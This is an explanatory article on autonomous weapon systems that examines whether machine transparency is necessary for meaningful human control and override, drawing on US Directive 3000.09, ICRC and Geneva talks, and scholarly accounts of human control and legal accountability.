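# Human control and override of autonomous weapons: is transparency a precondition?

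## What are autonomous weapons, human control and transparency?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. Such weapons need not contain artificial intelligence. For decades, defences on warships have fired at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The newer worry is that armed forces are fitting similar functions to small attack drones, often with machine-learning software that can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Turkish news channel Anews reported that in November 2026 the states extended the talks by two years and left open whether any new rules will be binding.

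A recurring argument in these debates is that people must keep control over the use of force, and that nobody can control or sensibly trust a machine without seeing how it reaches its decisions. Transparency would therefore be a precondition of control. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "control" and "transparency" mean, since people use both words in several senses.

### Degrees of autonomy

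Many writers take their definitions from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive under which American forces develop and use these weapons. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let an operator intervene and terminate an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Such an intervention is one form of override, which means any human action that stops or changes what an activated weapon is doing or about to do.

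Academics more often describe where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous class and treats "on the loop" as closest to the operator-supervised class. Weapons in neither class are usually called "out of the loop".

| Class | Place of the human | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing |
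|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | The operator | No attack begins |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead |
| Other autonomous | Out of the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead, and perhaps nobody can stop it |

The fit is imperfect. The Department counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. A human is therefore in the loop at launch but may be out of it a moment later. The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes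 earlier, when the tanks have since scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may find and attack them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

The hardware doesn't determine a weapon's class either. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. A change of procedure could move the same drone from one row of the table to another.

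The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the Geneva Conventions, describes autonomous weapons by how they are triggered. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a person activates the weapon, and its surroundings then trigger it when sensor data match a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target, such as the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva, provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that a weapon can still be a LAWS when a human has set the parameters of its targets.

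### An air-defence battery and a drone without a link

Two cases make these distinctions easier to hold on to.

The first is a supervised air-defence battery that guards an airbase. Its radar detects a fast object, and its software compares the object's speed, height and course with stored profiles, labels it a hostile missile and assigns an interceptor. An operator watches the screen, and the interceptor launches unless she stops it. *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* (Breeze, 2023) describes the American Patriot and Phalanx, long-serving systems similar to this imagined battery, as having autonomous features under a human operator. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, gave the naval version as his classic example in Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, a Romanian news report of November 2026. Against a very fast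 missile, the crew only supervises and does not approve each interception, and the danger to civilians at sea is limited. The danger may be greater on land, where airliners may use the same airspace.

The second case is a loitering munition that has lost its radio link to jamming. A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area and dives on a target. While the link works, an operator can look through the drone's camera, pick a target and perhaps call off the dive. What the drone does after losing the link depends on its design. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that the operator had already selected. The Russian V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence has described it as an autonomous munition. A more cautiously designed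 drone would abort or disable itself. Before 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense's directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets after losing communications, but the 2023 text has no such clause.

Override is difficult in both cases. The battery's operator has a working stop button but only seconds to judge whether to press it. The drone's operator might have ten minutes to think, but the stop button has no effect once the link is lost, which leaves a weapon designed for human supervision unsupervised.

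### What the law asks of people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs the use of every weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its duties matter most here. Under distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing suitable means and calling off the attack if the facts change.

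These duties bind people. A machine can carry out a process that resembles distinction, for instance by firing only at certain heat patterns, but the commander who expects it to do so still has to apply the law. Article 36 (2016), a British non-governmental organisation, builds on this point in its background paper for the Geneva talks. It observes that the rules require human judgment for each "attack", a unit of action with some limit in space and time. If a weapon may roam for days and strike repeatedly on one authorisation, the meaning of "an attack" becomes so broad that a single judgment covers events nobody weighed. The organisation concedes that existing law does not clearly settle how narrow an attack must be, and much of the later dispute concerns that gap.

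Even in a single strike, the time between activating the weapon and its firing matters. In Gisel's example, a fighter surrenders or is wounded during that time. The law then protects the fighter, but the weapon may not detect the change.

### Three phrases for human control

The term "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 the British government assured parliament that weapon systems would always be operated under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry held that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The organisation Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that a promise of "human control"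 without further detail rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission.

It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information, including why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The idea therefore required one kind of transparency from the beginning.

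The phrase caught on quickly and emerged as a major theme of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, where delegations from 87 countries met in May 2014, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Many who took it up dropped the words "over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2014) noted that this left open whether people were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. According to the institute, some take control to mean that a human makes every critical decision, while others think good design and predictable behaviour can supply enough control without a human in the loop for each attack.

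By 2016 Article 36 had a reply to the charge that "meaningful human control" is vague. It derived the concept from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, is not in control in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" marks the threshold that these premises imply, which states still have to negotiate. Until they do, "effective" or "appropriate" would be just as vague. The reply is fair, but it means that two governments can endorse the phrase and disagree about nearly every weapon.

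American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack, when choosing the weapon, the area and the time, whereas control suggests some continuing power over what the weapon does. The phrase also refers to the use of force in general, not to individual attacks. The policy does not require a human to approve or watch each engagement, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), treats the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement as a myth about US policy. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. A drone hunting radars beyond radio range could therefore in principle meet the American standard but fail Article 36's if it went from one attack to the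 next without fresh human judgment.

The Geneva draft of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose stated purpose is to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The measures under it are limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, along with timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. The phrase leaves open when the human has to act. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked delegations whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye later said that, in its view, "control and human judgment" in the group's final text of September 2026 creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

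### Transparency of what, and to whom

Transparency is the availability of information about a system to a given person. Someone who calls for a "transparent" weapon could be asking for any of four kinds of information:

- the reasoning behind one decision, such as why the battery's software labelled this radar track a missile and not an airliner ("reasoning" is shorthand here for the path from sensor data to output, and implies no thinking);
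- the system's current status, such as whether the battery is in automatic mode, which track it will engage next, or whether the drone's link is still up;
- its tested limits, meaning the conditions in which trials have shown it to work well, badly or not at all;
- its design records, such as the training data, the software versions and the engineers' reasons for their choices.

The people who might receive the information also differ in their time, access and purpose. An operator works from a screen and has seconds or minutes to act. A commander decides beforehand whether to use the weapon in a particular place, and carries much of the legal burden. An engineer or tester may have months and can examine the software. An investigator arrives after something has gone wrong and needs to establish what happened and who should be held responsible.

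Information that helps one of these people can be useless to another. A map of the pixels that most influenced a classification could show a tester that the software has learned to recognise shadows instead of vehicles, but it would probably only distract an operator with eight seconds left. The drone with the broken link is a more extreme case, because its operator's screen has gone blank and neither its status nor its reasoning can reach anyone in time to matter. What the commander learned before launch about the drone's tested limits is still of some use. The investigator may find that the warhead destroyed any onboard memory.

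Campaigners do not always want the most demanding kind of transparency. *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots delivered in Geneva in March, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. The coalition welcomed understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. These mainly concern the system's status and tested limits, so a user could have all of them without any explanation of why the weapon picked a particular truck.

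### Explainable, predictable, reliable

People often use "explainability", "predictability" and "reliability" in place of "transparency", but the terms mean different things. Explainability is the capacity to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. An engineer may have access to every number inside a neural network and still be unable to explain its output. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. Reliability is how consistently it performs as intended in the conditions for which engineers tested it.

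In 2016, Article 36 listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology together as aids to human control, but defined each separately. "Transparent" meant only that practical users can understand how the technology works. Article 36 treated predictability as depending on what the weapon encounters as well as on the machine itself. In equally complex environments, the outcome is harder to foresee when a weapon operates independently over a larger area and for a longer period. UNIDIR adds that a predictable action can have a surprising result, and that a weapon its programmer finds predictable may still surprise a commander.

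A weapon can be understandable and reliable without being predictable, as the anti-personnel mine shows. Gisel counts it as an old form of autonomous weapon, although the American directive leaves mines out of its scope. Anyone can understand how a pressure mine works and why a given one exploded, and it may be thoroughly reliable, but whoever lays it cannot foresee whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Conversely, image-recognition software could be opaque to its own engineers and still behave the same way in ten thousand trials over open water.

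In particular, reliability measured in one setting is a poor guide to reliability in another. If the air-defence battery has performed well in tests on a desert range, the resulting reliability figure applies to desert ranges. The crew would be less able to foresee what the battery will do if it were moved next to a civilian airport, even though the figure would not have changed.

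## Why might human control require a transparent machine?

A crew that moved its air-defence battery from a desert range to a civilian airport would probably want to know how the software distinguishes missiles from airliners, so as to judge whether it might go wrong in the new place. The argument that control requires transparency generalises that wish. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give a blunt version for AI of every kind: people can intervene effectively only when they understand how a system makes its decisions. Writers on weapons are usually more guarded. Put together from their texts, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

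1. People control a weapon only if those who use it make informed decisions about its use.
2. A decision to use an autonomous weapon is informed only if the person who makes it knows what the weapon will do and why.
3. Nobody can know what an autonomous weapon will do, and why, unless the weapon is transparent.
4. Therefore, people control an autonomous weapon only if it is transparent.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But each premise has to state a necessary condition, using "only if" or "unless". If transparency merely helps people foresee what a weapon will do, it follows only that transparency helps them control it. "Transparent" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument, but the premises suggest different kinds of information.

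The premise about informed decisions mostly concerns things outside the machine, such as the target, the civilians near it and the purpose of the attack. For the weapon itself, the premise supports transparency about its current status. For example, a battery operator who wrongly believes the system is in manual mode isn't making a decision when she doesn't press the stop button.

The premise about knowing what the weapon will do and why contains two demands. The first requires information about the weapon's tested limits, and the second requires the reasoning behind particular outputs. A person can have one without the other. For example, an operator may know from trials that a drone's seeker confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk, but not know what in the image causes the error.

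The premise that such knowledge requires transparency is ambiguous in the same way. To predict what a weapon will do, test results may be enough, perhaps supplemented by design records, since an inventory of the training data shows which conditions the software was not trained on. Understanding why the weapon behaves as it does requires some account of its reasoning. Two diplomats could therefore agree that human control requires transparency while one wants a good test report and the other wants a weapon that displays its reasons for selecting each target.

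### Lists of conditions

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for that year's Geneva talks, come close to stating the whole argument. Heather Roff is a scholar of international relations, and Richard Moyes was then managing partner of Article 36, whose two starting premises the paper shares. They list four elements of human control:

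- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Their notion of transparency goes further than the one in Article 36's own paper of the same year. They say designers should build the system so that a user can, "if necessary", interrogate it about the decisions, goals, subgoals or reasoning behind its actions. They also want feedback on the system's status, showing the operator whether it is working within its proper parameters and, if she changes its goal, whether the change has taken effect. They add that engineers should design the interface for the practical user, not for an ideal one in a laboratory.

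It is harder to say how strictly Roff and Moyes mean the list. They introduce the elements as things that "enhance" human control and say that the list isn't definitive, but towards the end they write of elements "required" for meaningful human control, and of "sufficient" transparency. If the elements only enhance control, the paper doesn't support the strict argument, because a weapon that is poor in transparency might make up for it in predictability or reliability. Roff and Moyes call those two the primary metrics by which people can tell whether their creations still work as intended. If the elements are required, some transparency is necessary, but states would have to negotiate how much, and Roff and Moyes regard that choice as political.

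Either way, they don't think a transparent machine is enough. Control also depends on what the commander knows about the place where she will use it. Even if she could see every calculation a drone made, it could still surprise her over a town she knows nothing about.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from the weapons that armed forces already use. To show what "meaningful" excludes, they borrow a case from Peter Asaro, who advocates a ban on autonomous weapons, in which a person in a room fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person fires the weapon but hardly controls it. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also knows about the target only through sensors and processors,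 and a computer guides the missile after launch. They think the difference is that the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate.

They derive three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that humans can control its use effectively, and the operators are properly trained to do so.

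This version keeps the premise about informed decisions but weakens the next one. The primer quotes Article 36's 2013 demand that operators learn why a system has suggested an object as a target, and it approves of the organisation's word "adequate" for the information they need. But none of the primer's own three components includes the "why". Horowitz and Scharre hold that operators can effectively control even a "fire and forget" missile, which nobody can recall, because they understand how it will function in certain environments and what its limits are. Operators therefore need transparency mainly about a weapon's tested limits, and they get much of it through training. The knowledge can also be divided among people, so a pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the planners who chose it, provided that everyone involved answers for their own part.

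Horowitz and Scharre chose this standard mainly because a stricter one would condemn weapons that almost nobody objects to. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning academics, had asked in 2014 that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without it since at least the invention of the catapult. If control in this sense has rarely or never existed in war, its absence doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfect information, but a weaker one against demanding some explanation of how a weapon reaches its decisions. The maker of an older missile could probably explain how its seeker chose between two heat sources, and the pilot relied on that understanding, but perhaps nobody understands some machine-learning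 software that well.

### Tracking and tracing

A more philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The two Delft philosophers thought that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and they adapted one from the debate on free will. On that theory, in Liu and Xu's summary, people are responsible for what they do when their action comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people and machines working together, with two necessary conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a paper that van den Hoven co-wrote, define them as follows:

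- **Tracking:** the system, meaning the people and the machine together, should respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** among the people who design the system or interact with it, there should be one or more who properly understand it in both moral and technical terms, and to whom one can trace back what it does, what it can do and what effects it might have.

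Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate tracking and tracing with a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it rises and falls as the temperature does. It doesn't track humidity, because a change in humidity alone doesn't move it. Tracing would fail if the mercury moved at random, or if the person reading the thermometer didn't know that mercury expands when heated.

Suppose that a commander launched the loitering munition against an armoured vehicle, and that after its radio link failed, the vehicle's crew climbed out with their hands up. The surrender completely changes the moral reasons that bear on the attack, but the vehicle's heat pattern stays the same. A munition that responds only to heat will still dive, so it fails the tracking condition because its behaviour doesn't respond to the surrender. A munition that aborts whenever it loses its link does better, though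 crudely. Its behaviour varies with one thing its users care about, which is that somebody should be able to call off the attack, but it would also abort when the strike was entirely justified.

A munition out of radio contact could in principle be under meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control less on a causal connection between controller and machine than on how closely the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. The man with the light bulb has no control in this sense, even though his causal connection to his weapon is perfect.

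Tracing is a problem because different people hold different parts of the understanding it requires. An engineer may know the seeker thoroughly but not know that the munition will fly over a market. The commander may know about the market and the law but not that the seeker misidentifies lorries as armoured vehicles. If nobody has both the moral and the technical understanding, the condition fails. Training the commander in the seeker's weaknesses would satisfy it. It seems that briefing the engineer about the market might also satisfy it, because the definition accepts people who design the system as well as those who use it. The operator may not need to understand the weapon deeply if another relevant person does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how designers are to work out who the relevant person is.

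Neither condition mentions transparency. Tracking concerns what the system does, and a completely opaque weapon might happen to respond to all the right reasons. But under the original wording, which the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* quotes, a system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to moral reasons, so somebody has to be able to check that it does. That supports giving testers whatever they need for the check, but it doesn't settle whether they need to inspect the software or only run enough trials.

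### What reviewers and commanders must foresee

The legal version of the argument is strongest against machine-learning software. Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, define an opaque system as one whose inputs and outputs observers can see but whose way of connecting them they barely understand. They expect armed forces to use more opaque systems, because the tasks for which commanders most want autonomy, such as finding targets in a cluttered city, are the hardest for programmers to reduce to explicit rules. They accept that no rule of international humanitarian law mentions opaque software, but argue that many of the law's duties presuppose foresight, which opacity takes away.

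The weapons reviewer's duty comes first. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that adopts a new weapon to check whether the law would prohibit its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took this view of the M-87 Orkan rocket, which its users could not direct at specific targets in Zagreb. A reviewer can measure how far a rocket's shots stray, but for opaque software she has a reliability estimate that may not hold for battlefield inputs unlike the training data. For complex tasks, nobody can list every situation in which the system might fail.

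Kwik and van Engers compare interpretability at this stage to an exam in which students have to show their reasoning, since it lets a tester see whether the software has learned the task correctly. They don't demand perfection, because no weapon has ever been accurate every time and a single malfunction doesn't make one unlawful. But they urge states to consider how reliable software must be for them to accept it when nobody can rule out a bizarre failure.

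A commander has to judge proportionality before she attacks, because the rule concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". With an autonomous weapon, she has to anticipate how it will react to the number of people nearby, to whether they are hostile, and to whatever the enemy does to deceive it. Kwik and van Engers conclude that she needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation, but doesn't need to see how the algorithm works. Few commanders have the expertise to analyse software, and it is unrealistic to do so in the field when lives are at stake. They argue that the people who build and test the weapon should identify its weaknesses in advance and pass them on, if necessary with a ban on using it in certain conditions. As a warning, they cite the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq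 in 2003. The designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them.

The legal version therefore supports giving the reviewer some transparency about reasoning and design, and giving the commander transparency about tested limits. Its conclusion is fairly narrow, covering only "fully opaque" systems that offer no interpretability. The article's abstract says that using these systems "could" violate international law, while its introduction makes the stronger claim that they are inconsistent with states' obligations. For partly opaque systems, the article recommends a balance between interpretability and performance but doesn't say where it lies. It grants that interpretability may reduce performance, and that better performance might save lives.

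To work out what a commander should do, Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, collected proposals that states, organisations and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021, and arranged their common elements in the order a commander would meet them. The commander begins with awareness of the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact. She then decides whether to use this weapon at all. Military planners treat this decision as part of "weaponeering", and Kwik considers it the most powerful form of control. If the commander goes ahead, she exercises context control by limiting the targets, the area and the time, and perhaps by keeping a live link to an operator. Awareness and context control together enable her to predict what will happen. If she has taken all these steps, she is accountable, because she knew what she was doing and chose to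 do it.

Transparency is one part of one element in this scheme. It contributes to the commander's technical awareness, and Kwik writes only that states "may have to" design for some degree of it. He notes that transparent technology is on Article 36's list of requirements but not on the ICRC's. More importantly, he thinks tighter context control can compensate for poor awareness. A commander who can't understand a munition's seeker could restrict it to ten minutes over a stretch of sea she knows has no civilian ships. She would then have a good idea of what it will do because she had simplified its surroundings.

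This is a problem for the strict premise that nobody can foresee a weapon's behaviour without transparency. Yet Kwik also repeats the earlier conclusion that a lack of transparency could by itself rule out lawful use. The two claims are compatible if some minimum of understanding is always necessary and restrictions can replace only the understanding above that minimum. Kwik does not settle how much transparency a state has to build in.

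### Working out why a strike happened

After a munition hits the wrong building, investigators need to stop it from happening again and find out who, if anyone, was to blame. Kwik and van Engers derive both tasks from states' duty to suppress violations and prosecute the most serious ones.

To prevent a repetition, investigators need to know why the machine acted as it did. Perhaps an enemy decoy deceived it, or the software had a fault that dozens of other weapons share. Test records may list known weaknesses, but they can't show which of them, if any, was responsible. This is one of the strongest cases for access to the reasoning behind a single decision. A practical obstacle is that many of these weapons destroy themselves on impact. The munition with the broken link could not have transmitted a record beforehand, so any record would have to survive the explosion.

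Blame also raises issues of intent and causation. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a defendant must have known that the result would occur "in the ordinary course of events". A user who had no idea how the weapon worked can argue that nobody could have foreseen the strike, and he might escape even a lower standard that requires only awareness of a risk. Kwik and van Engers compare this to an American fraud case from 2017, in which a trader had used an algorithm to place false orders that moved the market. The court found intent largely because a witness testified that the trader had asked for exactly that function. Citing earlier legal scholarship, they doubt that the court would have convicted him if he had only told the software to maximise profit and it had learned to place false orders by itself. Causation also depends on what was foreseeable. A person who fires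 a missile in a high wind has still caused the damage if the wind blows it into an apartment block, because a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk. But if nobody can discover what made the software go wrong, nobody can say whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it. If the weapon is opaque, people who chose to remain ignorant could therefore escape blame.

Kwik's later framework partly avoids this problem. Under it, a commander who recklessly sends a poorly understood weapon into an unsuitable place has caused the resulting violation. Investigators would establish this by asking what she knew about the weapon's limits and which restrictions she imposed. They would need test reports, training records and orders more than the internal workings of a neural network. Roff and Moyes mention an even looser analogy of Roff's, which likens advanced autonomous weapons to the marine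 mammals that some navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and establishing this doesn't require knowing what the animal was thinking.

The accountability version of the argument shows that holding people to account may require transparency for investigators, sometimes about reasoning and sometimes only about records. This supports the original conclusion about control only if control includes accountability. Roff and Moyes include it because people behave differently when they expect to face consequences. Someone who thinks of control as the power to direct what happens might not agree, because an explanation that arrives a week after a strike can't have directed it.

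### From what it will do to how it reasons

Nearly all of these writers want somebody to be able to foresee what the weapon will do. The argument is weakest where it moves from this to the claim that somebody must know how the weapon reaches its decisions. The texts rarely state the premise this step needs, which is that nobody can have good grounds for predicting what a weapon will do, in the conditions in which they mean to use it, without an account of how it gets from sensor data to a decision.

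Kwik repeats an old, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed very good at telling friendly tanks from enemy ones, until somebody inspected it and found that it had learned to tell sunny days from overcast ones. A supporter of the further premise will point out that the test score was excellent and that only a look at the network's reasoning exposed the fault. A critic who thinks that tested predictability is enough will answer that a better test, with both kinds of tank in both kinds of weather, would have exposed it too. The supporter can reply that somebody would have had to think of testing for the weather. They disagree about whether behaviour in tested conditions can justify expectations about conditions that no tester thought of, and if so, how different those conditions can be from the tested ones.

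An operator may also need the software's reasons for something other than predicting its behavior. When the battery's operator decides whether to let an interceptor launch, the screen already shows her what the software will do, but she must judge whether the object really is a missile. For that she may need the software's grounds for the label, much as a judge needs the evidence before signing a warrant. This argument applies only where a person reviews individual targets and has time to weigh the grounds. It doesn't support requiring reasons from the munition that has lost its link, because nobody is there to review its choice.

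## What do military directives say about override and transparency?

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, described the United States' 2012 directive as "in many ways the world's first policy statement" on autonomous weapons, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has clauses on both override and transparency, but it doesn't require that a person be able to stop every autonomous weapon after activating it, and it doesn't clearly require any weapon to show its operator why it chose a target.

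### Limits that a weapon keeps by itself

Paragraph 1.2.a sets the general standard that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels", but the paragraph lists measures meant to make such judgment possible: testing and training, suitable hardware and software, and an interface that operators can understand.

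Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't meet those constraints must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

Here the weapon stops itself, whereas an override is something a person does. Suppose the commander allows the loitering munition thirty minutes over a five-kilometre square. If the wind carries it out of the square, it has to break off or get permission to continue. If its radio link is jammed, it can't get permission, so it has to break off. This works even if nobody is watching a screen, which is an advantage over a stop button.

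But a lost link doesn't trigger the rule, so a jammed munition that is still inside its square with ten minutes left may carry on. The rule also covers only dangers that somebody has written into the limits. If the crew of the targeted vehicle surrender in the twelfth minute, a munition that responds only to heat is still within its limits, and only a person with a working link could stop it.

### Override as the mark of one class

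The word "override" appears only in the glossary, where it helps define a class of weapon. The definition of an autonomous weapon includes, but isn't limited to, operator-supervised weapons, which operators can override. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. But this condition only defines the supervised class, and the Department can approve autonomous weapons outside it. For example, a drone that hunts radars beyond radio range would need approval from senior officials, but not an override.

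Two more general clauses come closer to requiring an override. One requires the interface of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions". Switching off the air-defence battery's automatic mode would presumably count. That would prevent the next launch, but it might not stop an interceptor already in the air. The clause also sets no time limit for the procedure to work and doesn't cover what happens when the operator's link is down.

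The other clause comes from the Department's five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the directive applies them to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the "governable" principle, the Department designs AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

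This principle could be read generously as requiring an override for every weapon that contains AI, but it doesn't specify whether a person or the system itself must do the disengaging, so an automatic cut-out might satisfy it. It also applies only to unintended behaviour. A heat-seeking munition that dives on a surrendering crew is doing what its designers built it to do, even if its commander now wants to stop it. The directive's separate definition of an "unintended engagement" would probably cover that case, because it includes force against people whom commanders did not intend as targets. But that definition supports a duty to make such engagements unlikely, not a duty to give someone the means to interrupt them.

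Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". A Defense Department official repeated the mistake after the 2023 revision. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes the official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

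The official may still have described practice correctly. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it added that the Department had never directly denied it. But practice is easier to change than a directive's requirements, so the distinction between them matters to anyone who relies on the official's assurance.

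### Transparent to whom?

The directive's strongest wording on transparency is in a list of features for hardware and software. The list includes safety mechanisms that follow Military Standard 882E (an engineering standard), "human-machine interfaces and controls", and technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Taken alone, this wording seems to endorse the view that control requires transparency.

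The rest of the sentence weakens them, because designers need only build in "appropriate" versions of these features, consistent with how serious a mistaken attack or interference by outsiders would be. A device that jams an enemy's radar might need less transparency than a missile battery. The glossary doesn't define "transparent", "auditable" or "explainable", or identify the "relevant personnel".

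The technology has to be transparent *to* the relevant people but explainable *by* them, not necessarily to them. An engineer who can explain to a review board how a seeker works would fit that description, even if no operator ever hears the explanation. The clause also concerns technologies and data sources, not the decision to attack a particular truck. An inventory of the training data and a good account of the software's design would therefore seem to satisfy the wording, although someone could argue that nobody can really explain a technology without being able to explain its individual outputs.

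A separate clause covers operators, and the word "appropriate" doesn't qualify its requirements for the interface. The clause is meant to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets, which is close to the first premise of the transparency argument. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". The battery's screen would have to make clear that the battery is in automatic mode and will launch unless the operator acts, but it would not have to show why the software labelled the track a missile.

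Information about a weapon's tested limits comes mainly through training. The armed services must make sure operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. According to Kwik and van Engers, the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of knowledge.

Design records fall mostly under the "traceable" principle, which calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, including through transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. These records would help a tester or an investigator, who has time to read them. The directive goes slightly further than the principle it builds on by adding the word "explainable".

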